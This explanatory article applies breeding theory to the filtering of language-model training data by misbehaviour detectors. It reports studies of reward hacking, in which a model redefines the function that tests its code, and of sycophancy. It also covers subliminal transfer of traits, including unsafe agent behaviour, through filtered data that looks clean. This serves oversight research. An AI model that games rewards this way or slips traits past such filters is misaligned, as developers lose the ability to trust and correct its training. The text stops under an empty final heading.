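# What breeding theory predicts when training data is filtered by a misbehaviour detector

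## How is filtering training data like selective breeding?

Selective breeding changes a population of animals or plants by controlling which ones reproduce. The breeder measures something about each one, breeds from those with the best measurements, and repeats the process with their offspring. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, do something similar when they have a model generate many outputs, discard some, and train the next version of the model on the rest. Sometimes they discard outputs that an automatic detector scored as likely misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task or agreeing with a user who is wrong. They are then trying to change something hard to observe by selecting on a score that is easy to observe. Breeders have long done the same, and they have a theory of what to expect.

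### One round of filtering

Suppose a model answers 10,000 prompts once each, and 1,000 of the outputs contain misbehaviour, though nobody knows which. A misbehaviour detector scores every output, and the developer flags those that score above a chosen threshold. The detector makes mistakes in both directions, flagging 700 of the 1,000 bad outputs and 450 of the 9,000 good ones. The developer deletes all 1,150 flagged outputs and trains a new model on the other 8,850, of which 300 are bad. Filtering has cut the share of bad outputs from 10% to about 3.4%. The new model then answers a fresh batch of prompts, which completes the round.

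These counts are illustrative, though *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) also usually uses a false-alarm rate of 5%. The 3.4% describes the training data. The new model might misbehave at that rate, at 9% or at some other rate, and counting examples in the old data can't determine which.

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes generating data, filtering it and training on what remains as a standard way to train agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps. The filter usually checks for success at the task, and it can remove a far larger share of the data than the one above. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), only 221 of 1,320 episodes passed the first round of checks on correctness and format. *STAR-S* (2026) comes closer to filtering for conduct, using a safety model to keep the outputs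 that refuse harmful requests or comply with harmless ones. The model trained on those outputs then generates the data for the next round.

Developers can also filter during reinforcement learning, which gives each output a numerical reward and makes high-reward outputs more likely. Wong and colleagues call this screening. At each training step, they drop the flagged outputs before updating the model. Each step is a small round of filtering, with 256 outputs (sixteen attempts at each of sixteen prompts), and a run on their coding task has 400 rounds. The main alternative is a penalty, which keeps the flagged output in training but lowers its reward.

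The comparison with breeding is useful only when a model's own behaviour supplies training data for its successor. Some filters don't meet this condition. For example, Anthropic used a classifier to remove harmful information from the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and then trained models from scratch on what remained. This kind of filtering changes what a model knows, but it doesn't use one model's behaviour to train the next.

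Detectors take different inputs, and many use the text of the output. In the coding task of Wong and colleagues, a model could cheat by redefining the function that tested its answer. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high training score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One of their detectors was a larger language model used as a judge. Its instructions described the task and reward hacking in general terms, without mentioning the loophole, and it returned a score from 0 to 10.

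With agents, the text is a long transcript. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave its monitors every message, tool call and tool result, with the model's written reasoning in one version and without it in another. Reasoning is unreliable evidence of what a model did, since a model can write down a plan and not carry it out. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a judge marks each transcript KEEP or DROP. The filtering prompt states that reasoning does not prove execution and requires the judge to compare it with the commands and their results.

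Another kind of detector, the activation probe, is a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it processes an output) rather than to the text. A probe might pick up something that a careful reader of the text would miss. The choice of input doesn't matter yet for the comparison with breeding, because each detector gives one score or verdict per output.

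### The genetics a breeder needs

A trait is any property in which individuals differ, such as height, milk yield or temperament. A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects one or more traits, and two cows can carry different variants of the same gene. Most traits that breeders care about depend on many genes with small effects, and also on feed, weather, illness and luck. Two cows therefore differ partly because of their genes and partly for other reasons, and only the genetic differences can pass to their calves. If a cow gave more milk only because she had better pasture, her calves won't inherit that advantage.

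Breeders can observe a trait only as a whole, not the inherited part that parents pass on, which geneticists call the breeding value, as *An alternative to the breeder's and Lande's equations* (2013) notes. They can estimate heritability, the share of the selected parents' advantage that reappears in the next generation. The breeder's equation multiplies that share by the advantage to give the expected change. Frank's *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) treats this separation of selection (who becomes a parent) from transmission (what the offspring receive) as the key to the whole theory. The same separation applies to filtered training data, where the rate is 3.4% in the kept data but unknown in the new model.

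Often breeders can't measure even the sum when they have to choose. A bull gives no milk, and an apple seedling may take years to bear fruit. Some measures of meat quality require a carcass, which is too late for that animal to become a parent. Resistance to a disease may show only in animals exposed to it, and exposing a whole herd is expensive. So breeders select on a marker, which is something they can measure early and cheaply in every candidate.

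In modern breeding, the marker is usually a place in the DNA where individuals differ in a way a laboratory can read. A marker is useful because a certain version of it tends to occur with a useful variant of a gene, often a nearby one, even if the marker has no effect of its own. Geneticists call this association linkage disequilibrium, and it can weaken over generations.

Selecting for one trait often changes others, whether or not anyone intends it. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) recounts that within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. A breeder who selects on a marker uses this kind of side effect on purpose, hoping that the target trait will change along with the marker.

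Developers use a detector for much the same reasons. To learn whether an agent cheated, a person may have to read the whole transcript and rerun the code, and nobody can do that for every output. Some harm comes to light only after release. A reward hack also passes the official check by definition. *Steering RL Training*, a post on the same kind of coding loophole, could count true cheating because the loophole was built for the experiment and the full set of real tests was available for comparison. The post notes that many real cases have no such ground truth.

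### The correspondence, item by item

The pairing used from here on runs as follows.

| Breeding | Filtering |
|---|---|
| Individual | One output |
| Population | All the outputs of a round |
| Target trait | True conduct: the tendency to misbehave |
| Marker | The detector score |
| Parents | The outputs that the filter keeps |
| Offspring | The next model's outputs |
| Generation | One round |
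| Inherited part of a trait | Whatever training on the outputs passes on |
| Non-inherited part | Effects of the prompt and of chance |

The last two rows need explaining. A language model picks its words by a weighted random draw, so the same model can cheat on a problem once and solve it honestly the next time. Some prompts also invite misbehaviour more than others, such as a coding problem too hard for the model to solve. If the filter mostly removes responses to hard problems, the kept set will look much cleaner, but the next model will still meet hard problems after training on few examples of honest work on them. Some of the apparent improvement is due to the change in prompts, much as some of a cow's milk yield is due to her pasture.

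The table has no row for genes because outputs have none. Outputs also don't mate. All the kept outputs train one model, so every new output descends from the whole set. These differences weaken the analogy less than they might seem to, because breeders were predicting the results of selection long before anyone could read DNA. Their basic equations contain only means, variances and correlations, which a developer can in principle measure for outputs too. It is harder to establish whether those equations still hold when gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights) replaces reproduction.

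In at least one documented case, model outputs acted as parents without anyone planning it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to training that rewarded a playful style. Some rewarded outputs mentioned the creatures, the creatures became more common in new outputs, and developers then used model outputs as examples for further training. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned the creatures. The case shows that a trait nobody selected can pass from one model's outputs into the next model's training, but it can't show how much of the growth came through reused outputs, because the reward was also encouraging the habit.

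One could instead treat whole models as the individuals. A laboratory that trains five candidate models, tests them and builds on the best scorer is breeding models, with the test score as the marker. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulates a population of models that each hold a set of beliefs. Each belief has an effect on the test score and a true value, and models that score well leave more copies. When beliefs' effects on the score were unrelated to their true values, about 35% of beliefs at the end of the simplest simulation were deceptive, meaning that they raised the score but did harm; when the two were perfectly correlated, none were. The simulation contains no neural networks, so the percentages illustrate the logic and are not estimates for real systems. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*,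 treats training samples as the individuals when one model learns from another's output, and whole models as the parents when developers merge them by averaging their weights.

The answer depends on whether we select among outputs or whole models. If a fault appears equally in every output of a model, an output filter can't select against it because no output is better than the rest, but candidate models may well differ in how much they show it. Below, "individual" means one output unless the text refers to whole models.

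The comparison with breeding raises the questions of how far true misbehaviour falls when a developer selects on the detector score, and how long the score keeps tracking misbehaviour once selection begins. A large fall does not guarantee that the score will keep tracking misbehaviour, because the detector's accuracy in round one is its accuracy on outputs that no filter has yet shaped.

### Who has made the comparison

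Debates about AI risk mostly use breeding as a loose analogy. Some writers prefer it to the analogy with natural selection because developers, like breeders, decide what to reward. Little work applies the mathematics of breeding to AI.

Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) make the most direct use of the breeder's equation in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, a study of image generators. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a set of pictures, had it generate a new set, fine-tuned the original model on that set, and continued for six iterations while the pictures got worse. They treated the pictures as individuals, the iterations as generations, and the amount of fine detail in a picture as the trait. Selection corresponded to a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. They modelled a high setting as breeding from the top 5% of pictures for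 detail, and a low one as breeding from the bottom 30%. The resulting curves follow the measured ones well. But they didn't discard any pictures, and the percentages only stand in for the generator's setting. The match is therefore good evidence that breeding equations can describe such a loop, but weaker evidence that they could have predicted what happened.

Soubki and colleagues come closer to the present subject, since they work with language models and with traits that the reward does not target. They treat pairs of prompt and output as a population and derive the Price equation, a general bookkeeping identity from evolutionary biology:

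change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs)

Here s is an output's trait score, and ω is the factor by which a training step changed the probability of that output. The first term is the effect of selection, which raises the average score if training favoured outputs with more of the trait. The second term is the effect of any change in the scores themselves. It is zero for a trait that can be judged from the text alone, such as sycophancy, because the same answer gets the same score whichever model produced it.

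Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small model learning multiple-choice arithmetic, with a user's hint in each prompt and a reward for correct answers only. When at least half of the hints were right, five of nine runs ended with a model that followed almost every wrong hint. The equation's running total stayed close to the measured change, and the final averages differed by less than 0.016 on a scale where full compliance is near 1. They present the equation as accounting, not as a forecast, because ω is known only after the training step. The breeder's equation does predict the next generation from the choice of parents, but it needs a value for heritability in advance.

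Neither group filtered outputs with a misbehaviour detector. Wong and colleagues did, but they didn't use breeding theory. Putting detector scores into a breeder's formula therefore gives a theoretical prediction that still needs to be tested in a trained model.

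## How much does one round of filtering reduce true misbehaviour?

The breeder's equation gives the change in a trait that breeders select on directly. The correlated response formula, whose derivation starts from that equation, gives the resulting change in a second, correlated trait. A developer who filters on a detector score needs the second formula, because the score is the trait being selected on and true misbehaviour is the correlated trait.

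### The breeder's equation

Suppose the plants in a field average 100 cm in height, and a breeder takes seed only from tall plants that average 110 cm. The 10 cm difference is the selection differential, S. If the offspring average 104 cm in the same conditions, the response, R, is 4 cm. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the parents' advantage that reappears in the offspring, which here is 0.4.

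To predict the 104 cm in advance, the breeder needs a value of h² from earlier data. The breeder can plot one point per family, with the parents' average height on the horizontal axis and the height of an offspring on the vertical. If the points scatter around a straight line, its slope is the share of the parents' advantage that their offspring can expect. The slope equals the covariance of the parents' average height and the offspring's height, divided by the variance of the parents' average height.

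Let VA be the variance of the inherited part of height, and VP the variance of height as a whole. An offspring receives, on average, half of each parent's inherited part, which makes the covariance ½VA. An average of two parents varies half as much as single plants do, so its variance is ½VP. The halves cancel, as the textbook chapter *Selection Response* shows:

slope = ½VA ÷ ½VP = VA ÷ VP = h²

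The line holds for every family, so it also holds for the average of the selected ones:

R = h²S

If all the differences in height come from the environment, h² is zero and selection changes nothing, as Gaydos, Heckman and colleagues (2013) point out in *Visualizing Genetic Constraints*.

A developer can't draw such a graph for model outputs, because no new output has one particular parent. They can still measure S on the kept outputs and R on the new model's outputs, then divide R by S. Yoon and colleagues express heritability for their image generator as this ratio. The ratio can predict the next round only if that round resembles the one in which it was measured.

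Parents also contribute unequally. *Univariate and Multivariate Selection* (Walsh 2016) includes an exercise in which five selected parents average 7 units above the population, but the best of them leave the fewest offspring. Weighting each parent by its number of offspring lowers the selection differential, S, from 7 to 4.69. With a heritability of 0.3, the expected response falls from 2.1 to 1.4. S should also be a weighted average in training if long outputs carry more weight than short ones, or if the developer repeats some examples.

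### How hard the filter selects

A differential of 10 cm is a lot for a crop in which nearly all plants are within 5 cm of the mean, and little for one that varies by a metre. Breeders therefore divide S by the standard deviation of the trait, which gives the selection intensity, i. If the trait follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the breeder keeps everything on one side of a cut-off, i depends only on the fraction kept:

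i = height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off ÷ fraction kept

If a filter drops the worst-scoring 10% of outputs, the cut-off lies 1.28 standard deviations from the mean, where the curve has a height of 0.1755. Dividing by the 0.9 that is kept gives i = 0.195. If the filter instead keeps only the best-scoring 10%, the height is the same but the divisor is 0.1, so i = 1.755, which is nine times as large. Dropping the worst tenth leaves most of the outputs in place, so the average score changes much less than it does when only the best tenth remains.

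Misbehaviour filters are usually mild because developers want to keep most of their data, whereas plant and animal breeders often breed from only a small minority. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on selection, uses the top 5% and the top 25% as its examples, with selection intensities of 2.06 and 1.27. Breeders' results can therefore overstate the effect of a mild filter.

### From the score to the conduct

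When a breeder selects on a marker, the target trait changes only to the extent that the inherited parts of the marker and the trait vary together. The derivation takes three steps.

- Selecting on the marker with intensity i changes the marker's inherited part by i × h(marker) standard deviations of that inherited part. This is the breeder's equation in other units, with h the square root of heritability.
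- A change of one standard deviation in the marker's inherited part goes with a change of r standard deviations in the target's inherited part, where r is the genetic correlation.
- One standard deviation of the target's inherited part equals h(target) standard deviations, σ, of the target trait itself.

Multiplying the three gives the correlated response:

CR = i × h(marker) × h(target) × r × σ(target)

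In filtering, i depends on how many outputs the developer drops. The heritability of the marker is the share of a difference in detector scores that would reappear in the scores of the new model's outputs. Noise in the detector lowers it. If a judging model gives the same transcript a 3 on one run and a 6 on the next, the filter keeps or drops some outputs because of noise. The heritability of the target is the corresponding share for true conduct. The effects of prompts and chance lower both heritabilities. The last factor, σ, measures how much outputs differ in conduct. If all outputs are equally bad, σ is zero and filtering cannot reduce misbehaviour.

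Walsh also writes the response as intensity times accuracy times the standard deviation of the inherited part. Accuracy here is the correlation between what the breeder measures and the target's true inherited value, and for a marker it equals r × h(marker). This differs from the accuracy developers report for a classifier, which is the share of outputs it labels correctly.

The genetic correlation is the hardest factor to know. A developer who compares scores with careful human labels learns the observed correlation, which mixes two sources:

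observed correlation = r × h(marker) × h(target) + r(E) × e(marker) × e(target)

Here r(E) is the correlation between the non-inherited parts, and each e is the square root of one minus the heritability. The observed and genetic correlations can be far apart. In an exercise in Walsh, milk yield and fat percentage in dairy cattle have an observed correlation of −0.20 and a genetic correlation of −0.36.

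The detector can also look more useful on labelled outputs than it is for filtering. If score and cheating are correlated only because hard prompts raise both, r is zero, and the next model will cheat as often as before on the same mix of prompts.

A breeder can measure the genetic correlation, r, with a double selection experiment. Walsh describes one in which separate lines of fruit flies from the same population were selected for 25 generations for more or fewer bristles on either the abdomen or the sternopleuron, another part of the body. Selecting on abdominal bristles separated the high and low lines by 31.0 abdominal bristles and 13.6 sternopleural bristles. Selecting on sternopleural bristles separated them by 35.5 sternopleural bristles and 11.1 abdominal bristles. The square root of (11.1 ÷ 31.0) × (13.6 ÷ 35.5) gives an r of 0.37. A developer could do the equivalent by training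 one model on outputs chosen by the detector and another on outputs chosen by careful review, then measuring both traits in both models. Walsh warns that estimates of genetic correlations have very large sampling errors. These errors would be even larger if misbehaviour were rare.

There is some evidence that language models show correlated responses in the expected direction. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic word problems, rewarding only correct answers, and tracked fifteen features of its internal activations. Generally, features that correlated positively with the reward at the start became stronger, those that correlated negatively became weaker, and those with almost no correlation changed little. The initial correlation predicted the size of a change less well than its direction. Most features levelled off after three to five of the twenty training steps, although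 the model's accuracy kept improving. Estimates from the Price equation, which are available only after each step, had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes.

### Treating misbehaviour as a threshold trait

The formulas need a trait that varies by degrees, but an output either cheats or doesn't. Geneticists had the same difficulty with diseases. In *The inheritance of liability to certain diseases*, Falconer (1966) proposed that each person has a liability, a graded quantity that combines inborn susceptibility with all the circumstances that make the disease more likely. People have the disease if their liability is above a threshold. On a scale where liability is normally distributed, the share of people affected can be used to calculate how far the average lies below the threshold. The average is 1.6 standard deviations below the threshold when 5% of people are affected, and 0.8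 below when 20% are.

An output's liability is the model's tendency to misbehave on that occasion, including the effects of the prompt and of chance. A model may produce an honest solution without ever considering cheating, or after drafting a cheat and dropping it. Both outputs count as good, but the second was closer to the threshold.

As an illustration, suppose the base rate is 1%, which puts the average tendency 2.33 standard deviations below the threshold. Suppose also that both heritabilities are 0.5, the genetic correlation is 0.6, and the spread of tendencies in the new model's outputs is the same as before. Then h(marker) × h(target) × r is 0.3, so the average tendency falls by 0.3 × i standard deviations.

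| Outputs dropped | Selection intensity | Fall in average tendency (standard deviations) | New rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-scoring 1% | 0.027 | 0.01 | 0.98% |
| Worst-scoring 10% | 0.195 | 0.06 | 0.85% |
| Worst-scoring 50% | 0.798 | 0.24 | 0.51% |
| All but the best-scoring 10% | 1.755 | 0.53 | 0.22% |

The mild filter removes about a seventh of the misbehaviour. The severe one removes more than three quarters, but it requires nine times as many outputs to produce the same amount of training data. A better detector would help the mild filter only a little. With a genetic correlation of 0.9 instead of 0.6, dropping the worst 10% gives a misbehaviour rate of 0.79%.

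### Clean data and a clean model

Developers more often describe a detector by its error rates. For example, a detector might catch 80% of bad outputs and wrongly flag 1% of good ones. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are bad, it flags 80 of them, along with 99 of the 9,900 good ones. Removing the flagged outputs leaves 9,821, of which 20 are bad, so the rate of bad outputs falls from 1% to about 0.2%.

Falconer's model predicts a much smaller fall in the new model's misbehaviour rate. The bad outputs have an average tendency 2.67 standard deviations above the general mean, but they are so rare that removing all of them would lower the mean by only 0.027 standard deviations. Falconer notes that healthy people likewise have almost the same average liability as the whole population unless the disease is very common. If the detector responds only to whether misbehaviour occurred and makes its errors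 at random, the average tendency of the kept outputs is 0.021 standard deviations below the general mean. This difference is the selection differential on the target trait itself. With a heritability of 0.5, the response is about 0.011 standard deviations, and the new model misbehaves at a rate of 0.97%.

There is a second way to reach the same number. Breeders often convert heritability from the liability scale to the yes/no scale with a formula that *Genotyping both live and dead animals to improve post-weaning survival of pigs* credits to Dempster and Lerner:

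h²(yes/no) = h²(liability) × z² ÷ [p(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of affected individuals, and z is the height of the normal curve at the threshold. For a heritability of 0.5 and a rate of 1%, the yes/no heritability is only 0.036. Filtering lowered the rate in the data by 0.8 percentage points. Multiplying that by 0.036 gives a reduction of about 0.03 points, which again leaves a rate of 0.97%.

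Heritability shows the same drop between the scales in real animals. For depigmentation in Nellore cattle, *Comparison of linear and threshold models for genetic evaluation of morphological defects* reports a heritability of 0.54 on the liability scale and 0.12 after conversion. A separate model fitted directly to the yes/no records gave 0.11.

A theorem about language models points to a very different result. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves that ideal training to predict the next word in a filtered collection of texts recovers the distribution of those texts, provided the model can represent it. In that case, the new model would misbehave at the rate in its data, 0.2%.

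The two predictions differ because the breeder's calculation carries over only the average tendency. It assumes that the new outputs vary around that average as widely as the old ones did, so some of them again fall beyond the threshold. Even if both heritabilities and the genetic correlation were 1, the calculation would predict a misbehaviour rate of about 0.6% after the worst 10% were dropped, although the remaining training data would contain no misbehaviour.

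For animals, this assumption is reasonable over a generation or so. When very many genes each have a tiny effect, selection hardly changes how common any variant is, and mating keeps producing new combinations. Models don't mate, but new prompts and random sampling also spread their outputs out again. If training reproduces the thinned tail as well as the average, the breeder's calculation underestimates the reduction. If the model reverts to behaviour from its earlier training, even 0.97% could be optimistic. Experiments on trained models are needed to find out which happens.

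The running example has the same gap between data and model. If the non-inherited parts of score and conduct also have a correlation of 0.6, the worst-scoring 10% of outputs contain about 65% of the bad ones. Dropping that 10% lowers the misbehaviour rate in the data from 1% to about 0.4%, a fall of 0.6 percentage points. The predicted rate for the new model is 0.85%, a fall of only 0.15 points. A developer who reports only the fall in the data may therefore be overstating the benefit by a factor of four.

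### When a detector beats direct observation

Developers could skip the detector and have people look for the misbehaviour itself. Breeders compare indirect selection with direct selection by dividing one response by the other:

CR ÷ R = [i(marker) × r × h(marker)] ÷ [i(target) × h(target)]

Indirect selection does better when this ratio exceeds 1. If both methods select equally hard, that happens only when the marker is heritable enough to make up for an imperfect genetic correlation, and this is uncommon. Falconer writes in *Selection in different environments* that correlated responses are in general smaller than direct ones, and that many experiments have confirmed this.

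Walsh gives the exception of a forester who wants pines that grow fast in the field. The heritability of growth is 0.2 in the field and 0.5 in a greenhouse, where conditions vary less. Choosing seedlings in the greenhouse gives 1.27 times the response of choosing them in the field if the genetic correlation between the two settings is 0.8, but only 0.79 times if it is 0.5.

In the running example both heritabilities are 0.5, so at equal intensity the ratio of the response from filtering on the detector's score to the response from filtering on true misbehaviour is the genetic correlation, 0.6. Filtering on the detector's score is therefore less effective at equal intensity, but equal intensity is hard to achieve in practice. If reviewers read all 10,000 outputs and label every one correctly, they can remove the 100 bad ones, which lowers the average tendency by 0.013 standard deviations and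 the predicted rate to 0.96%. They then have nothing left to select on, because the other 9,900 outputs all have the same label. If they can read only a twentieth of the outputs, they achieve about a twentieth of that response.

A graded score doesn't have this limit. Under the example's assumptions, the detector matches the perfect reviewers once it drops about 1.8% of outputs. When it drops 10%, its response is more than four times theirs, because it also removes good outputs that were close to being bad.

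This advantage depends on the score distinguishing between honest outputs. If a detector gives nearly every honest output the same lowest score, dropping more of them achieves nothing. The scores must also vary with the part of the tendency to misbehave that training passes on, not with the length of the output or the difficulty of the problem. A developer evaluating a detector for filtering should therefore check how well it ranks the outputs that pass, which a catch rate and a false-alarm rate don't show.

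### The assumptions behind the numbers

The derivation's first assumption is that the relationship between parents and offspring is linear. If it isn't, the average of the selected parents doesn't determine the average of their offspring. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives the example of a group of extreme parents and a group of middling parents that have the same average but whose offspring can have different averages. Likewise, a filter that removes a few flagrant cases and one that removes many borderline cases could produce the same S but have different effects on the next model.

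Normal distributions of both the inherited and non-inherited parts guarantee a straight line. Falconer regarded normality as a choice of scale, because nobody can measure liability and so we may define it to be normally distributed. This doesn't fully solve the problem because, as *An alternative to the breeder's and Lande's equations* points out, the breeder's equation needs both parts to be normal, and a scale that makes one normal can distort the other.

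Falconer also excluded diseases caused by a single major gene, where liability jumps instead of varying smoothly. Some reward hacks may also be all-or-nothing. A model that has learned to redefine the function that tests its code either does so or doesn't, and there may be few intermediate cases for a filter to remove.

Even when these conditions hold, the usual formula is approximate for yes/no traits. *Prediction of selection response for threshold dichotomous traits* derives a more exact formula and applies it to choosing sires by their offspring's performance, where the usual predictions are off by up to 15–20%. For rare misbehaviour, converting a shift in tendency into a new rate is probably the least reliable step, because it depends on the shape of the distribution more than two standard deviations from the mean, where only one output in a hundred lies.

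## Does a model inherit what its filtered data contains?

The breeder's calculation predicts that a model trained on the filtered dataset will misbehave 0.97% of the time, while a model that imitated the same dataset perfectly would do so 0.2% of the time. Because the filter is the same in both cases, the difference comes from transmission, which is whatever happens between the kept outputs and the outputs of the model trained on them. The Price equation separates the effect of transmission from the effect of selection.

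### Selection and transmission

George Price derived the equation around 1970. Suppose that each output makes up a share q of the population before selection and a share q′ afterwards. Under a filter, q′ is zero for a dropped output and slightly larger than q for a kept one. Let z be an output's trait score, and z′ the average score of its offspring. Summing over all outputs (Σ), the mean changes from Σqz to Σq′z′. Adding and subtracting Σq′z splits the change in two:

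R = Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z)

The first sum is the covariance of the trait with fitness, where an output's fitness is its share after selection divided by its share before. This covariance equals the trait's mean in the kept group minus its mean in the whole group, so it is the selection differential, S. The second sum, the transmission term, is the average difference between offspring and their parents, with each parent weighted by its contribution.

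The Price equation applies even though no output of a new model has an identifiable parent. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* notes that the assignment of descendants to ancestors can be entirely arbitrary. Whichever assignment a developer chooses, the second sum equals the new model's average minus the average of the kept data.

In the field of plants, the selected parents stood 10 cm above the mean and their offspring 6 cm below the parents, so R is 10 − 6 = 4 cm. The breeder's equation adds the assumption that offspring always lose the same proportion of their parents' advantage. If a share h² of it reappears, the transmission term is −(1 − h²)S, and

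R = S − (1 − h²)S = h²S

Filtering the 10,000 outputs cut the share of bad ones from 10% to 3.4%, so S is −6.6 percentage points. The table shows four rates at which the new model might misbehave.

| New model's rate | Selection | Transmission | Response | R ÷ S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% (perfect imitation of the data) | −6.6 | 0 | −6.6 | 1 |
| 8.9% (threshold model, heritability 0.5) | −6.6 | +5.5 | −1.1 | 0.16 |
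| 10% (no inheritance) | −6.6 | +6.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 12% (filtering backfires) | −6.6 | +8.6 | +2.0 | −0.30 |

The filter controls only the selection column, which a developer with careful labels can calculate before training. The transmission column contains every other cause of change, which for a model includes its earlier training, the learning rate and any change in the prompts. The equation allows the case in the last row.

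Critics of the equation, such as the biologist Martin Nowak, call it a mathematical tautology that can fool people into believing they have built a model. Frank, who had used the word "tautology" himself, agrees but replies that restating a quantity in an equivalent form can still reveal something about it. Both points apply here. The equation shows that predicting the effect of filtering requires a prediction about transmission, but it doesn't supply that prediction.

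Soubki and colleagues' transmission term for sycophancy was zero because their measure of fitness, ω, already included the effects of training. When fitness depends only on the filter, the transmission term includes those effects instead.

### Predicting the model from its data

If transmission were a fixed proportion, developers could measure a trait in the training data and predict how much it would change in the model. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a character trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it as the difference between the mean activations from responses that show the trait and those from responses that don't.

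The method scores a dataset by comparing activations for the dataset's responses with activations for the responses the model would naturally give to the same prompts, and measuring how far they differ along the persona vector. This score resembles a selection differential, with the model's natural responses as the unselected population. Researchers can train one model on several datasets to check whether higher scores go with larger changes in behaviour.

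*where do llm values come from* applied this and two similar measures to 265 values, such as intellectual property rights and luxury. The researchers ranked the values by how strongly a dataset favoured each, trained a model on the dataset, and compared the ranking with how the model's values actually changed. Most of the correlations were positive, and a sample of 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions. The researchers call their results somewhat inconclusive. Many of the values rise and fall with a model's general willingness to refuse requests, so a method that detected only this willingness would have scored fairly well.

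In one of two side experiments directly relevant to filtering, they fine-tuned a model on only the safer half of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. This made the model safer than fine-tuning on the whole collection did, even though it saw less data. Selection on the data therefore produced a response in the intended direction.

The other experiment trained a model on pairs of responses, favouring the safer one in each pair, and the model became less safe. The favoured responses were safer than the rejected ones but less safe than the model's own responses would have been. In breeding terms, comparing the favoured responses with the rejected ones measures the selection differential from the wrong population. Developers avoid this mistake if they filter a model's current outputs and train that same model on them. If the outputs come from an older or less safe model, the filtered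 data may still be worse than the new model's starting behaviour.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a cruder prediction, namely whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given failure, such as deception. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. When asked directly, leading language models scored only 0.48 to 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A system that combined a language model's reading of the data with past failure rates scored 0.80.

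The most useful signal in that system was how strongly the data pushed towards misbehaviour of any kind, which mattered much more than whether the data matched the particular failure in question. This is a problem for a developer who filters for one kind of misbehaviour and expects to change only that.

The same researchers used their signals to drop suspect examples from UltraChat, a real fine-tuning dataset, and trained models on the rest. In most cases, filtering led the models to choose fewer misaligned answers on multiple-choice questions. In an audit of open-ended behaviour, filtering had little advantage over keeping all the data. The estimated response can therefore be substantial or close to zero, depending on how the developer measures the target trait.

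### Training on everything

If developers train a model on its own outputs without dropping any, S is zero and any change in the trait is due to transmission. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, ran this experiment with seven traits, including sycophancy, misalignment and a superstitious optimism. For each trait, they gave a model the trait by fine-tuning it on examples. They then sampled its answers to questions about everyday dilemmas, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, and repeated the cycle.

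The traits mostly held steady or faded. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, a mystical and effusive tone stayed roughly constant. Since every cycle started from the original model, the answers alone must have carried the tone. In a version that used free-form documents instead of chat, a trait grew by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth was also sensitive to the number of initial examples. With 24, superstitious optimism increased in some runs, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle.

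Growth was reliable only when each cycle continued from the previous model and training favoured that model's answers over the original model's. This procedure has a selection term because it pushes the model towards whatever distinguishes the previous model's answers from the original's.

These results favour near-perfect imitation, at least when there is enough data and the trait is obvious in the answers. A tone that appears in most answers is probably easier to pass on than a cheat that appears in one output in a hundred. Roe and colleagues also removed nothing from the data, so their results don't show that a model would imitate the absence of a trait that had been filtered out equally well.

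### Traits that pass through clean data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass between models through data with no visible trace of it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. A "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues sequences of numbers. The researchers delete any response that contains something other than correctly formatted numbers and train a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before the training.

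Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that the format filter removed 23–38% of the number data in those experiments. The surviving data scored zero on the visible trait, so any increase in the student's trait came through the transmission term. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with code and with written reasoning. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) report in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* that unsafe agent behaviour can also pass to a student this way.

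Vo and colleagues measured how much of a trait survives when models train on filtered data. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model until it mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. It then produced 30,000 number sequences, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on the sequences that contained only digits and punctuation. Across three chains of models trained this way, the first student mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers, which fell to 21.1% after ten generations. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

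Those figures come from favourable cases. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because a large share of their outputs passed the filter. Among eight teachers that all mentioned owls every time, this share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. A teacher that answered mostly in words left its student with very little data, and the student did not acquire the trait.

#### How much passes on

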